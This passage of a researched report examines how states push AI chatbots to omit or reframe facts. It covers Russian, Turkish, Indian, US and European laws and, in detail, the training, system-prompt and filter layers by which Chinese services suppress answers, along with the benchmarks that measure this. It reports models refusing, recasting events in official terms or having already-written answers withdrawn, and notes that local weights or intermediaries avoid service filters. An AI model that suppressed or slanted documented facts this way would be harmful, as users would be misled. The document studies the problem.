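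The two Russian models, YandexGPT and GigaChat (made by the state-controlled bank Sberbank), stood out for their refusals. Both refused most often when asked about people born in Russia, and had very high refusal rates in Russian. Their refusals used canned wording, which suggests that filters produced them.

This pattern alone would not prove a mandate. Google's Gemini, with its default safety settings on, refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries, though no American law required this. A company may be most cautious about politicians in its own market. The Russian case is different because of the criminal law and Kraynov's explanation.

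The results on silent omission are weaker. YandexGPT had a high omission rate, but so did the American model Claude, and both gave shorter answers than most. Noels and colleagues point out that the standard for what an answer should mention came mostly from Western models, which may exaggerate omissions by the others. They add that such a test usually cannot establish intent. The models date from 2024, so the exact rates are mainly of historical interest.

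*The AI lens of cognitive warfare* (Samokhodskyi, 2026) describes a newer but much smaller test of six chatbots. It used seven questions about Kremlin claims, such as whether Ukraine staged the Bucha massacre, each asked in English, Ukrainian and Russian. Two evaluators scored the 126 answers, according to Respublica. In Russian, one of the chatbots, Alice, endorsed the Kremlin's line in six of its seven answers and refused none of the questions. In English, it refused six of the seven. In Ukrainian, it mostly either refused or gave pro-Kremlin answers, according to *Russia's war in Ukraine* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026).

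Seven questions are too few for precise percentages, and the project had EU funding and a Ukrainian policy expert as its author, so a sceptic might want someone else to repeat it. However, Samokhodskyi filmed Alice writing an accurate English answer about Bucha and then replacing it with a refusal. That evidence doesn't depend on the scoring, and it shows that the model could produce the fact and that the service removed it.

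Yandex may have moved from refusal in 2024 to reframing in 2026, as officials had wanted, at least in Russian. But the tests used different questions, and the refusals have not stopped. In an informal comparison from July 2026 by Russia Matters (2026), Alice did not answer a question about who was responsible for the war continuing. In Meduza's *Ethics abroad, control at home* (2026), Anna Ryzhova, who studies how language models are adapted to Russian propaganda, explains why Alice and GigaChat refuse even innocent questions about Vladimir Putin.

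Russian companies seem to block whole subjects, including the government's own version of them. *Generic visuality of war* (2025) tested Kandinsky, Sberbank's image generator, which rejected 49% of prompts about the war in Ukraine, while Midjourney, an American competitor, rejected none. Kandinsky even blocked some prompts that described Russia "liberating" Ukrainian cities, which is the Kremlin's own term. This suggests that Sberbank is trying to avoid trouble rather than spread propaganda. *GigaChat Family* (2025), a technical paper by Sberbank's developers, mentions a "censorship filter" in the programming interface but says only that it handles inappropriate content, which could mean little more than obscenity.

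### Russian laws about the Second World War

Russia also restricts what people may say about history. Publicly comparing the Soviet Union with Nazi Germany is an offence, and since September 2026 the authorities have been able to freeze the assets of Russians abroad whom they accuse of this or similar offences, according to Meduza's *Putin signs law allowing seizure of property of Russians abroad* (2026). In April 2026 Putin signed a law that punishes denial of the Nazi "genocide of the Soviet people" with a fine of up to 3 million rubles or up to three years in prison, according to Meduza's *Putin signs law criminalizing denial of Nazi genocide of Soviet people* (2026).

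The denial law, like bans on Holocaust denial, protects a true account, since Nazi Germany killed millions of Soviet civilians. Historians can reasonably argue about whether "genocide of the Soviet people" is the right description. It would be unwise to let a Russian model report that argument, but its answer would still include the killings.

The ban on comparing the Soviet Union with Nazi Germany is more dangerous to the historical record. In August 1939 the two countries secretly agreed to divide Poland, and both invaded it the following month. In 2016 Russia's Supreme Court upheld a fine against Vladimir Luzgin, a man from Perm, for sharing a text that said they had attacked Poland together. The court relied on an older law against "rehabilitating Nazism", but the case shows that people can be punished under these laws for statements about documented events. A Russian chatbot that describes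 September 1939 fully and accurately therefore carries some legal risk. A few dozen prompts could settle whether Russian models actually leave out the Soviet invasion.

### Russia's AI law

In July 2026 Russia adopted its first law on AI, which covers models with at least a billion parameters. It creates two kinds of approved model. A "sovereign" model must come entirely from a Russian developer, while a "national" one may include foreign components released under an open licence. According to sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026), both kinds must comply with Russian law and with "traditional spiritual and moral values". Meduza's *Russia's State Duma passes law regulating AI* (2026) cites an industry source who said that Sberbank's model would qualify as sovereign and Yandex's as national.

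A 2022 Russian presidential decree lists "historical memory" among the country's traditional values, so a model that contradicts the state's account of the war against Nazi Germany could fail on that ground.

The digital ministry published draft rules for the check in November 2026, described in TV Rain's *Минцифры разработало правила проверки ИИ-моделей* (2026). A developer would have to disclose the model's architecture and size, confirm that its servers are in Russia and give the examiners unlimited access through its programming interface. The examiners would put test questions to the model and compare the answers with reference data, partly using other AI models. The Ivannikov Institute for System Programming, part of the Russian Academy of Sciences, would do the work at the state's expense. In August the plan had been to use several independent laboratories, according to CNews' *Российские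 ИИ будут проверять на духовность и нравственность* (2026), so the draft would give the state more control over the check.

The draft would take effect on 1 March 2027. The test is voluntary, but passing it can make a model eligible for state support and public contracts (BFM.ru, *В России ИИ можно будет проверить на духовность и нравственность*, 2026). The law does not yet set specific penalties. It doesn't ban foreign models, but the government can reserve certain uses for approved Russian ones, probably starting with state information systems (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*, 2026). Systems already in use by March 2027 have until September 2032 to switch if they keep their data in Russia.

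The law is weaker evidence of mandated omission than the older speech laws because it lists no facts and its tests don't exist yet. But officials have been fairly open about what they want from it. Putin has said that a model trained on "foreign values" quietly passes them on to its users and that Russia must control how its own models behave. Meduza reported that Boris Rapoport, a Kremlin official, told a congress of political consultants on 2 December 2026 that the state needs to build its preferred ideology into AI quickly.

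### Turkey and India

On 9 July 2025 a court in Ankara blocked access to some posts by Grok, the chatbot that Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. Prosecutors said the posts insulted President Erdoğan, the republic's founder Atatürk and religious values, a crime punishable by up to four years in prison, according to Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025). The case concerned about 50 posts. A minister said Turkey had not banned Grok outright but would do so if necessary. Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) reports that the chatbot stayed available in the country and that xAI said it was removing inappropriate posts.

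The state's role in this case is clear, since there was a court order and a threat of harsher measures. But the order concerned insults, which are not part of the historical record, and Grok was producing abuse in several countries that week, including praise for Hitler. On the available evidence, this was state censorship of a chatbot but not a mandated omission.

Turkey is still worth watching. Critics say the authorities often use the law against insulting the president to stifle dissent, while the government says it protects the dignity of the office. A separate law makes it a crime to insult the Turkish nation, and prosecutors used it in 2005 against writers who spoke about the mass killing of Armenians during the First World War. If a court applied that law to a chatbot's answer about the killings, it would be mandating an omission as clearly as China does.

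The Indian dispute is a borderline case of state-mandated removal. In February 2024 a user asked Google's Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. The chatbot answered that critics had accused Modi of pursuing policies that some experts called fascist. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a junior minister for information technology, said publicly that the answer broke India's internet rules and several provisions of its criminal law. Google said that it had worked quickly to address the problem and that Gemini was not always reliable on political subjects. On 1 March the government told platforms to get its permission before offering unreliable or insufficiently tested models to Indian users. It dropped that demand two weeks later, after an outcry from start-ups.

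Although whether Modi is a fascist is a matter of opinion, it is a verifiable fact that scholars and critics have called some of his policies fascist. If Google removed Gemini's sentence saying so because a minister had threatened the company with the criminal law, it removed a documented fact under state pressure. The argument against calling this a mandate is that Google had its own reasons to act. Gemini had answered more cautiously about some other leaders, which looked unfair, and the company was already in trouble that month over the historical images Gemini produced. Google also restricted the chatbot's answers about elections around the world that year. The minister's threat is probably best described as a demand that coincided with what the company wanted to do anyway.

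### Vietnam, Thailand, Iran and Belarus

Ball and Hackemann name Vietnam, Thailand, Belarus and Iran among the countries where others have reported state intervention in models or attempts to build models that follow the government's agenda. They don't describe a specific case in any of the four, so there is nothing to test against the definition.

Vietnamese and Thai law make a mandate easy to imagine. Vietnam's 2018 cybersecurity law prohibited online content that distorts history or denies "revolutionary achievements", wording that closely resembles that of China's campaign against historical nihilism. An obvious test would be to ask a model about the Communist Party's land reform of the 1950s, in which it executed thousands of people. In Thailand, insulting the king carries three to fifteen years in prison for each offence, and truth is no defence. A company offering a chatbot there has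 good reason to keep it from discussing the monarchy's role in Thai politics. These are inferences from general laws, not evidence of how any Vietnamese or Thai model behaves. For Iran and Belarus, even this indirect evidence is lacking.

### The American order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that allows federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office (OMB), sets them out. "Truth-seeking" models prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry and indicate uncertainty. "Ideologically neutral" models are nonpartisan and do not manipulate their answers in favour of what the order calls ideological dogmas, with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI)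 as its main example.

The memo gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their internal procedures, and it also prompts them to change existing contracts (Government Executive, 2025). The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* reports that companies that want federal business must measure and disclose political bias in their models. By May 2026 the instructions had reached individual departments, and guidance from the Department of Energy (2026) says agencies must enforce the two principles when they buy models.

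Read literally, the order requires companies to be accurate about history, which is the opposite of a mandate to omit facts. It also responded to a real distortion that Google itself had chosen to introduce. In early 2024, Gemini's image generator drew America's founders and Vikings as people of various races. The order covers only what the government buys, and a company can largely comply by disclosing how it instructs its model.

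The case against the order rests on its definition of DEI, which includes the use of concepts such as "systemic racism" and "unconscious bias". If a federal employee asks a model why so few black Americans could get a mortgage in the 1940s, an accurate answer has to mention that federal housing officials marked black neighbourhoods as bad risks and refused to insure loans there. This is a documented act of government and also the standard example of systemic racism. A cautious company might tone the answer down, and it might do the same in the version it sells to everyone else because maintaining two models is expensive.

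That would be a mandated omission of the kind that vague Chinese rules produce, but so far it is a prediction. Confirming it would require showing that a model gave a fuller answer before the order than after it, and that the contract was the reason. Until then, it is fairer to call the order a condition of sale that contains a politically loaded definition. Ball and Hackemann are more worried, and cite pressure from the Trump administration on companies to remove instructions about diversity from their models. Removing such instructions can make a model more or less accurate, depending on what the instructions were.

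### European bans on denying genocide

A 2008 European Union decision requires member states to punish people who publicly deny or grossly trivialise genocide in a way likely to incite violence or hatred. Germany's law on Holocaust denial allows up to five years in prison, and France has had a similar law since 1990. Prosecutors have begun to apply these laws to AI, though none was written with it in mind. In November 2025 Grok wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were for disinfection against typhus, a common claim among Holocaust deniers. Prosecutors in Paris added the post to an existing investigation of X.

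The French procedure looks a lot like Turkey's, in that prosecutors in both countries used a general speech law against particular posts after they were published. Unlike the Turkish posts, the French post denied a documented fact. The Nazis murdered about a million people at Auschwitz, most of them in gas chambers.

Critics of these laws have a better argument when the dispute is over a legal label. In 2015 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Switzerland had violated the free speech of Doğu Perinçek, a Turkish politician, by convicting him for calling the Armenian genocide an "international lie". Perinçek had not disputed that massacres took place, only that they amounted to genocide. If a law required models to treat such a label as settled, they would have to omit the documented fact that some governments and a few historians reject it. The ruling makes such a law less likely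 in Europe, though a cautious developer might still block the whole subject.

The developers of TildeOpen, a model for European languages, filtered Russian state propaganda out of its training data without a government mandate. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) gives two reasons: an audit had found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from a pro-Russian network in about a third of their answers, and Russian law suppresses competing accounts, so ordinary Russian web text mostly repeats the official one. The paper cites the Latvian media regulator's list of restricted Russian domains as a precedent, but that list limits access to websites and does not cover model training. If a government made the list compulsory for training data, the only remaining question would be whether the filter also removed true statements. A filter that works by topic could easily remove them, because accurate Russian-language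 reports about the war use the same words as the propaganda.

### How these systems differ from China's

Nearly all of these rules are vaguely worded. Developers must guess what counts as "discrediting" the army, "traditional values" or "ideological dogmas", just as they must guess what counts as "harming the nation's image" in China. A company that guesses wrong can lose its chatbot in Russia or a federal contract in the United States.

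China is unusual in acting before anyone sees an answer. Turkey, India and France all reacted to something a chatbot had already told the public. Reacting afterwards leaves a record, because there is a court order or a minister's statement, and users have usually saved the answer. Outsiders can therefore see what the state objected to and judge whether it was true. When a Chinese company trains its model to pass the regulator's tests, the forbidden answer may never appear.

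Russia's planned tests would bring it closer to the Chinese system than any other country discussed here, but there are large differences. Chinese companies mostly write their own test questions and must file before they launch, whereas a Russian company could skip the test and give up the benefits. Russians can also still use foreign chatbots, and by Rapoport's count more than half of Russian AI users do. The law firm Denuo notes that a "national" model may build on open foreign ones such as Qwen and DeepSeek. Some Russian models could therefore contain Chinese omissions from the start.

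The Russian draft provides for publishing the test questions, though no more than once a year, whereas China has never published the questions its officials ask. If the final version keeps this clause, anyone will be able to see which parts of history the state tests and put the same questions to other models, although the ministry could leave awkward questions off the published list.

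## Where in a chatbot the omission is made

When Yandex's Alice wrote an accurate answer about Bucha and then replaced it with a refusal, the omission happened after the model had produced the facts. A company can also intervene much earlier. If someone asks a Chinese chatbot "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?", the company has six ways to stop or change the answer:

1. Leave documents about 1989 out of the pre-training text.
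2. Post-train the model to refuse or to give an approved answer.
3. Put hidden instructions in front of the question.
4. Check the question before passing it to the model.
5. Check the results of any web search the chatbot runs.
6. Check the answer while the model is writing it.

Training shapes the model's weights, while the instructions and checks are part of the service that runs the model. A user who downloads the weights therefore avoids the service's instructions and checks but not the effects of training.

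### Training text and post-training

In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) ran QwQ-32B, an Alibaba model, outside the company's service and asked it to summarise what happened in Tiananmen Square. Its written reasoning covered the protests of April 1989, martial law, the crackdown of 3 and 4 June and the disputed death toll. It then refused to answer because the topic was "highly sensitive and politically complex". Alibaba's data filtering had not removed the subject, and no service filter was running, so the refusal most likely came from post-training.

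QwQ-32B, however, refused very few questions. *R1dacted* mainly examines DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that DeepSeek released in January 2025. On sensitive Chinese subjects, R1 often skipped its usual written reasoning and gave either a stock refusal or a canned passage praising China's position. It refused to answer a question about the historical significance of Tiananmen Square. When asked about the background to Taiwan's independence movement, it said that Taiwan has always been "an inalienable part of China's sacred territory".

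Naseh and colleagues collected 10,030 such cases in English. They took their topics from an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet and their questions from Reddit, Twitter and an OpenAI model. They threw out any question that any of three non-Chinese models treated as unsafe and, of the rest, kept those that R1 suppressed. R1 gave the canned passage in 97.3% of these cases and openly refused in 2.7%.

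R1's suppression rate on this collection is 100% by construction, so a separate test with 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects is more informative. R1 suppressed every question on 66 of the subjects, and two-thirds of the questions on the least affected subject, the Great Leap Forward. The test covered only subjects that Chinese censors already care about, so these figures don't measure how often an ordinary user would encounter suppression.

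DeepSeek seems to have added most of the suppression late in training. Its general-purpose model V3, which contributed to R1's training, suppressed information on only 13.4% of the 10,030 questions. The questions were chosen for their effect on R1, which exaggerates the gap between the two models somewhat but is unlikely to explain all of it. R1's suppression rate on the same questions also varied by language. It was 99.6% in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi, perhaps because DeepSeek put less effort into training R1's behaviour in Korean and Farsi.

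Post-training can produce this behaviour with very few examples. Naseh and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples plus 30 of R1's canned answers about Taiwan. The resulting model suppressed answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its mathematics and science scores barely fell. But it also began to suppress answers about other political subjects.

R1's suppression also depended on the task. When the researchers gave it censored Chinese articles and Wikipedia pages to summarise or translate, they saw no sign of suppression. DeepSeek had apparently trained the model to react to direct questions.

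### Hidden instructions

A company can also use the system prompt to tell the model to avoid 1989 or describe it in official terms. There is little public evidence about how Chinese services use this option. The instructions stay on the company's servers, so a user sees only the answer, which may look the same as the result of post-training. The changes to Grok's answers, described earlier, show that a company can shift a chatbot's politics within days by changing the system prompt, without retraining the model.

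### The checks around the model

The most detailed study of the remaining controls is *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, which Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. With three experts on Chinese information controls, they wrote 80 potentially sensitive questions, each in English, the simplified characters of mainland China and the traditional characters of Taiwan and Hong Kong, for a total of 240. Software typed each question into five live services with web search on, starting a new conversation every time, and repeated the whole exercise five times between 9 and 16 March 2025.

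The researchers also recorded and decrypted the data passing between their browser and each company's servers. This let them compare what a service sent with what it left on the screen, and work out when it had intervened.

This table gives the number of questions that each service blocked in at least one of the five runs:

| Service | English (of 80) | Simplified Chinese (of 80) | Traditional Chinese (of 80) | Total (of 240) |
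|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 59 | 61 | 66 | 186 |
| Kimi (Moonshot) | 37 | 39 | 41 | 117 |
| DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 | 88 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 16 | 24 | 22 | 62 |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 3 | 5 | 6 | 14 |

The table counts only visible interventions by the service, not answers that follow the official line, so Doubao's low total doesn't mean that it answered frankly. Doubao came first for compliance in the Fudan University test described earlier, and a service has less to block when its model already gives acceptable answers.

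DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao all blocked the Tiananmen question at the input stage in both Chinese scripts, before any search and before the model generated any text. They also blocked "What does 'May 35th' mean?", which uses a coded term for 4 June. When one of these four services blocked a question at this stage, it generally did so in all five runs. Baidu-Chat blocked a question at this stage only once in the whole study.

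Qwen blocked two of the three questions about disputed sovereignty when they were asked in English but usually answered both fully in Chinese. The reason isn't clear, though a company might worry more about how an English answer would describe Taiwan.

A web search can supply facts that a developer left out of the training text. Seven of the 33 websites that appeared most often in the search results, including Wikipedia and the *New York Times*, are inaccessible in mainland China. Kimi intervened 121 times after the search but before the answer, and Baidu-Chat did so 69 times. Baidu-Chat also stopped 38 attempts after announcing a search but before showing any results.

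DeepSeek searched the web for only about 15% of the questions that passed its first check. It answered 22% of the questions it searched for, compared with 88% of the rest. The gap could arise because the search results led the model to write things that the filter caught, or because DeepSeek tended to search on the most sensitive questions, which it would have answered less often anyway.

A service can censor at the answer stage by checking the text as the model writes it and replacing it with an error message if something forbidden appears. Baidu-Chat made 79% of its blocks at this stage and DeepSeek 62%. Of 349 cases in which a service blocked an answer at least once, only 29 (about 8%) were blocked in all five runs.

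The inconsistency arises because a model's answer to the same question varies, and one version may contain a forbidden name that another leaves out. The most reliably blocked questions were those whose answers nearly always contain forbidden material. "Who is the leader of China?" is hard to answer without the words "Xi Jinping", and DeepSeek blocked its own answer in at least four of the five runs in each language. Baidu-Chat did the same with a question about sources of tension between the United States and China, to which answers tend to mention territorial disputes in the South China Sea.

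### What the hidden answers show

In the recorded traffic, Ablove and colleagues found much of the text the services had hidden. Qwen's servers sent a complete and harmless reply naming Xi as China's leader, but the user was left with a warning about "inappropriate content". On average, the answers that DeepSeek and Qwen cut off were nearly as long as the ones they let through, while Kimi's were less complete. Baidu-Chat sent whole answers to the browser but displayed only part of them, sometimes only a word or two.

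In these cases the model could produce the text, but the service withheld it. This rules out the possibility that the model had never learned about the subject or had failed to answer. It is about the most direct evidence of deliberate removal possible without a document from inside the company.

Because search was switched on, some of the hidden text may have come from web pages rather than the model's weights. The recordings also cannot show what four of the five models would have written in reply to the Tiananmen question in Chinese, because when a service stops a question at the first check, there is no hidden answer to find.

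Users can't easily tell these controls apart. When DeepSeek blocked a question, users saw an ordinary-looking refusal with no warning, and the filter's role could be seen only in the network traffic. Wording is also an unreliable clue. Noels and colleagues treated identical refusals as a sign of a service filter, but Ablove and colleagues found word-for-word identical refusals written by the models themselves. The DeepSeek model's refusal began "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question", and Naseh and colleagues got the same sentence from R1 when they ran it outside DeepSeek's service. Canned wording can therefore come from a model's weights, which weakens the case that filters produced the Russian models' refusals.

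### Why companies keep old-fashioned filters

Chinese companies were filtering chat messages and search queries by keyword long before they had language models. ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* describes keyword filters as a layer of security on top of post-training. The security company Qihoo 360 presented its filter at the launch of its model.

Post-training should suit a censor better, because an approved answer attracts less attention than a paragraph that vanishes, but it doesn't work every time. When Ablove and colleagues tested questions that the model itself sometimes refused, it refused them in three of the five runs on average. At that rate, if 1,000 people asked such a question, about 400 would get something other than a refusal.

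Approved answers were unreliable too. China dismissed Qin Gang as foreign minister in 2023. When Qwen was asked why in simplified Chinese, one of its five answers was that he had not been dismissed and that this was "a normal cadre rotation exchange". The other four acknowledged the dismissal and mentioned reports of an extramarital affair.

A company that is legally responsible for every answer can't accept that risk. Cleaning the training text won't solve the problem either. Ablove and colleagues argue that there is too much text to remove everything objectionable, and that a model can invent forbidden statements even in reply to innocent questions. A keyword filter, by contrast, treats the same question the same way every time.

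Filters are blunt and can stop people from learning who leads China, even though this protects nobody, including the leader. If the company checks each answer before displaying it, users have to wait, but if it displays the text immediately, some users will read a forbidden sentence before it disappears.

### The same controls in 2026

All five services have changed since March 2025, so the exact counts are out of date, but the methods are still current. AIthropology Lab's *The answers that disappear* (2026) describes a test on 17 November 2026 in which researchers asked DeepSeek in Spanish whether Weibo and other Chinese platforms delete feminist posts. The chatbot found 29 search results, opened five pages and began to summarise them. It correctly noted that the internet regulator's clean-up campaigns target the promotion of "extreme feminism". All of this then disappeared, and DeepSeek's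 usual message that the topic is beyond its current scope replaced it.

This test put six questions to nine models on one evening, which is too little to estimate how often this happens. But it shows that DeepSeek was still withdrawing text after displaying it, and doing so in a language that few people in China read. Ablove and colleagues had found the same pattern of blocking when they connected from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan.

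Filters also operate on the programming interfaces that companies sell to other businesses. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, Spörer (2026) gave twenty models questions about company reports, along with the relevant extracts. Moonshot's own interface to Kimi K2.6 rejected 20 of the questions as "high risk". When Spörer sent the same requests to the same model through an intermediary, the model answered all 20, so the filter must belong to Moonshot's interface.

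The questions themselves were not political. Eight of the 20 questions concerned the distiller Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi, and two concerned Ralph Lauren, whose filing mentions disruption from protests in Hong Kong. Another six concerned Nintendo, and those refusals have no apparent reason. Three DeepSeek models rejected five questions about Kweichow Moutai through DeepSeek's interface. Such refusals were very rare, with 18 left in the final results out of 23,736 attempts with Chinese models. They show, however, that a service may check the documents a user supplies as well as the question.

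Spörer found that three other Chinese models refused nothing, but he cautions that this is weak evidence about the companies' own services, because he reached all three models through intermediaries. It is just as easy to mistake a service's blocks for a model's refusals. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* counted blocks by Alibaba's platform as refusals by Qwen, and the paper acknowledges that its experiments cannot separate the service from the weights. A refusal rate measured through a company's own interface reflects both the model and the service.

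### What changes when a user downloads the weights

When someone runs a downloaded copy outside the company's service, the six controls divide as follows:

| Control | In the company's service | In a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Selection of training text | Present | Remains |
| Post-training | Present | Remains unless someone retrains the model |
| Hidden instructions | The company writes them | The user writes them or leaves them out |
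| Check on the question | Present | Gone |
| Check on search results | Present | Gone, along with the company's search |
| Check on the answer | Present | Gone |

Whoever runs a copy of the model chooses its system prompt and any filters. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, evaluated DeepSeek V4 on rented cloud hardware with the system prompt DeepSeek recommends, but it could have chosen another. Most people can't run the largest models themselves. R1, for example, has 671 billion parameters and needs far more memory than a home computer has. They are more likely to use a copy hosted by another company, which may add its own filters.

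How much censorship disappears when people run a model themselves depends on the model. Nearly all of it disappeared with QwQ-32B. Naseh and colleagues ran that model themselves and counted 13 clear refusals, most of them about Tiananmen, in 10,030 questions, but they found much stricter censorship of the same model on Alibaba's official website. R1 was still censored when run locally. This difference helps explain why Woo's sources saw much of the censorship vanish on their own computers while other researchers did not.

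Newer open models also have omissions in their weights. In July, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* that an open DeepSeek model had generated the claim that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs. In October, CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* described research on Alibaba's freely available Qwen, whose answers did not acknowledge the violence in Tiananmen Square or the suppression of the 2019 protests in Hong Kong. By then, people had downloaded Qwen more than three billion times.

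An English-speaking user may not notice the omissions, because they can vary by language. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, another open-weight model, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. A developer who tests such a model in English and then offers it to Chinese speakers in Sydney or Vancouver could unknowingly pass on its omissions.

Suppression in the weights doesn't always survive distillation, in which a developer uses one model to train another. DeepSeek distilled R1 into six smaller models built on Qwen and Meta's Llama, and Naseh and colleagues found that none suppressed more than 0.3% of the questions that R1 had suppressed. Albergotti describes a similar case. The DeepSeek model denied the camps, but a model distilled from it said that China had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". This is probably because developers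 mostly distil skills such as mathematics and coding, so the training examples contain few political answers to copy.

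## How models answer questions about suppressed events

When no filter blocks the exchange, Chinese models asked about a suppressed event often decline to answer or give a fluent answer that favours the official account. Early studies mostly counted refusals. By late 2026 several leading Chinese models rarely refused, but many of their answers still left out or recast what had happened.

### Refusals, short answers and errors

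Pan and Xu's study, published in *PNAS Nexus* in February 2026, is still the best baseline. Its 145 questions came from events that Chinese censors had removed from social media, events in Human Rights Watch's reports on China from 2015 to 2022, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the authorities had blocked individually before blocking the whole edition in 2015. For much of the list, the researchers therefore did not have to guess what the state would suppress.

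In 2023, researchers questioned three Chinese models (BaiChuan, ChatGLM and Baidu's Ernie Bot) and four American ones (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two versions of Llama 2). They added DeepSeek and GPT-4o in 2025. All nine models are now well out of date. The Chinese models refused to answer far more often than the American ones. In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o almost never refused.

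Pan and Xu counted refusals by searching short answers for phrases such as "sorry" and "I cannot". The results agreed with human readers' judgments more than 90% of the time, but this method can't detect a long, polite answer that leaves out the facts. So they also measured the length and accuracy of the answers.

BaiChuan's answers averaged 172 Chinese characters, which is only a few sentences. Refusals are short, but the Chinese models still gave shorter answers on average than the American models after Pan and Xu removed the refusals. Pan and Xu chose the 30 less sensitive questions by leaving out dissidents and repression, then checked that Baidu's censored search engine returned information on each subject. Chinese and American answers to these questions were about equally long, so the Chinese models could evidently write a full answer about Chinese politics when the subject was safe.

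The accuracy results are more mixed. DeepSeek was completely wrong about 22% of the time, but BaiChuan and ChatGLM were completely wrong about 8% of the time, within the GPT models' range of 6% to 10%. These figures can't count refusals as errors, because BaiChuan's would then be above 60%. A model that refuses most questions has fewer chances to give a wrong answer. If the 8% is a share of all BaiChuan's responses, including refusals, about a fifth of the answers it gave were completely wrong.

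Two of the answers that Pan and Xu classed as inaccurate are also early examples of reframing. Asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, a Chinese model replied that no official information in China identified him as one, and added that everyone should obey the law. Asked about internet censorship, a model left out the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites, and wrote that the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law".

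Pan and Xu's study has two limitations that matter when interpreting its numbers. They kept the wording of each question fixed, but calling Ai Weiwei an "artist" instead of a "pro-democracy activist" might change the answer. They also queried the models through programming interfaces, which may behave differently from the apps most people use. When they tried Ernie Bot by hand, the service responded to some questions by suggesting a new topic and erasing the conversation.

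### Tests of current models

In October 2026, the company Interpretic AI asked Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B the same questions in Chinese. Another language model judged 98 of the 113 answers on sensitive subjects (87%) to be censored, according to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026). "Censored" is a broader category than refusal, so 87% is not the refusal rate. Interpretic did not say which model judged the answers or whether a person checked any of its decisions. The company also distributes an edited Qwen, which scored 4 out of 113, so it had an interest in making the original look bad. Nobody appeared to have replicated the test by the start of November.

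Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, published a larger benchmark on 28 September 2026. The company put 967 hand-picked questions to six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, on subjects including the Tiananmen protests, Taiwan, Xinjiang and internet censorship. Its grading system sorted the answers into balanced explanations, repetitions of the Party's position, evasions and refusals. Between 17% and 41% of each model's answers were balanced, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026).

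Aleph Alpha sells "sovereign" AI to governments and companies and competes with the models it tested, so it benefits if they score badly. But it published its method and sample answers, so others can check them. The Western models Mistral Small and Claude Sonnet 5 gave balanced answers 92% and 70% of the time. No state is known to have required Claude to omit these facts, so an unbalanced answer on this benchmark is not necessarily the result of censorship. However, the best Chinese model tested still scored 29 percentage points below Claude.

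The Chinese models mostly gave balanced answers to general questions unrelated to China, but they sometimes included the official line unprompted. When Aleph Alpha asked Qwen 3.6 about censorship in the United States, the model gave a fairly balanced description, then ended by defending China's approach to governing the internet as a way to keep society stable. A reader could come away from such an answer with Beijing's view of censorship even if every statement about the United States were accurate.

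The exact percentages in these tests mean little, because the tests used different models, questions and definitions. Hirundo, another company that publishes a modified Qwen, found censorship, bias or propaganda in 47% of a Qwen programming model's answers to 500 questions it wrote itself. Interpretic's figure for a different Qwen model was 87%, and between 59% and 83% of the Chinese answers in Aleph Alpha's test were not balanced. In all three tests, modern Chinese models frequently failed to give a straight answer on these subjects.

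CBS News reported similar research on Qwen in October 2026 and summed up the model as having no memory of Tiananmen Square and no tolerance for Winnie the Pooh, the cartoon bear Chinese internet users have long used to mock Xi Jinping. The claim about memory is probably wrong if it means the model lacks the facts. As described earlier, Alibaba's older QwQ-32B wrote out the events of June 1989 in its reasoning before refusing to discuss them. CBS News also named Airbnb and Uber among the American companies that use Qwen.

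Not every Chinese model behaves this way. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) asked models from several countries hundreds of open-ended questions about China and scored the answers for "pro-China lean". Asked whether China violates human rights, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" and cited extensive documentation by the United Nations, journalists and others. Among recent Chinese models, only DeepSeek's refused political questions at a high rate. The others rarely refused but often endorsed official positions.

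Ozerov's score measures opinion as well as omission. Whether an answer defends or criticises the Chinese government doesn't determine whether it leaves out important facts. His results also depended on how the models were tested. When forced to answer yes or no, the models reasoned much more about what response the tester expected, and some scores changed substantially. Running Chinese models inside software for coding agents typically reduced their refusals and their endorsements of official positions. A model's answer to a single question in a chat window therefore only partly predicts what it will write elsewhere.

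### Reframing in descriptions of pictures

Yang and colleagues made the most careful attempt to measure reframing separately from refusal. They tested seven Chinese and two non-Chinese models (Mistral's Pixtral and Meta's Llama 3.2). All nine are small open-weight models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, that can interpret images. Each model received every task three times in Chinese and three times in English, which produced 21,708 answers.

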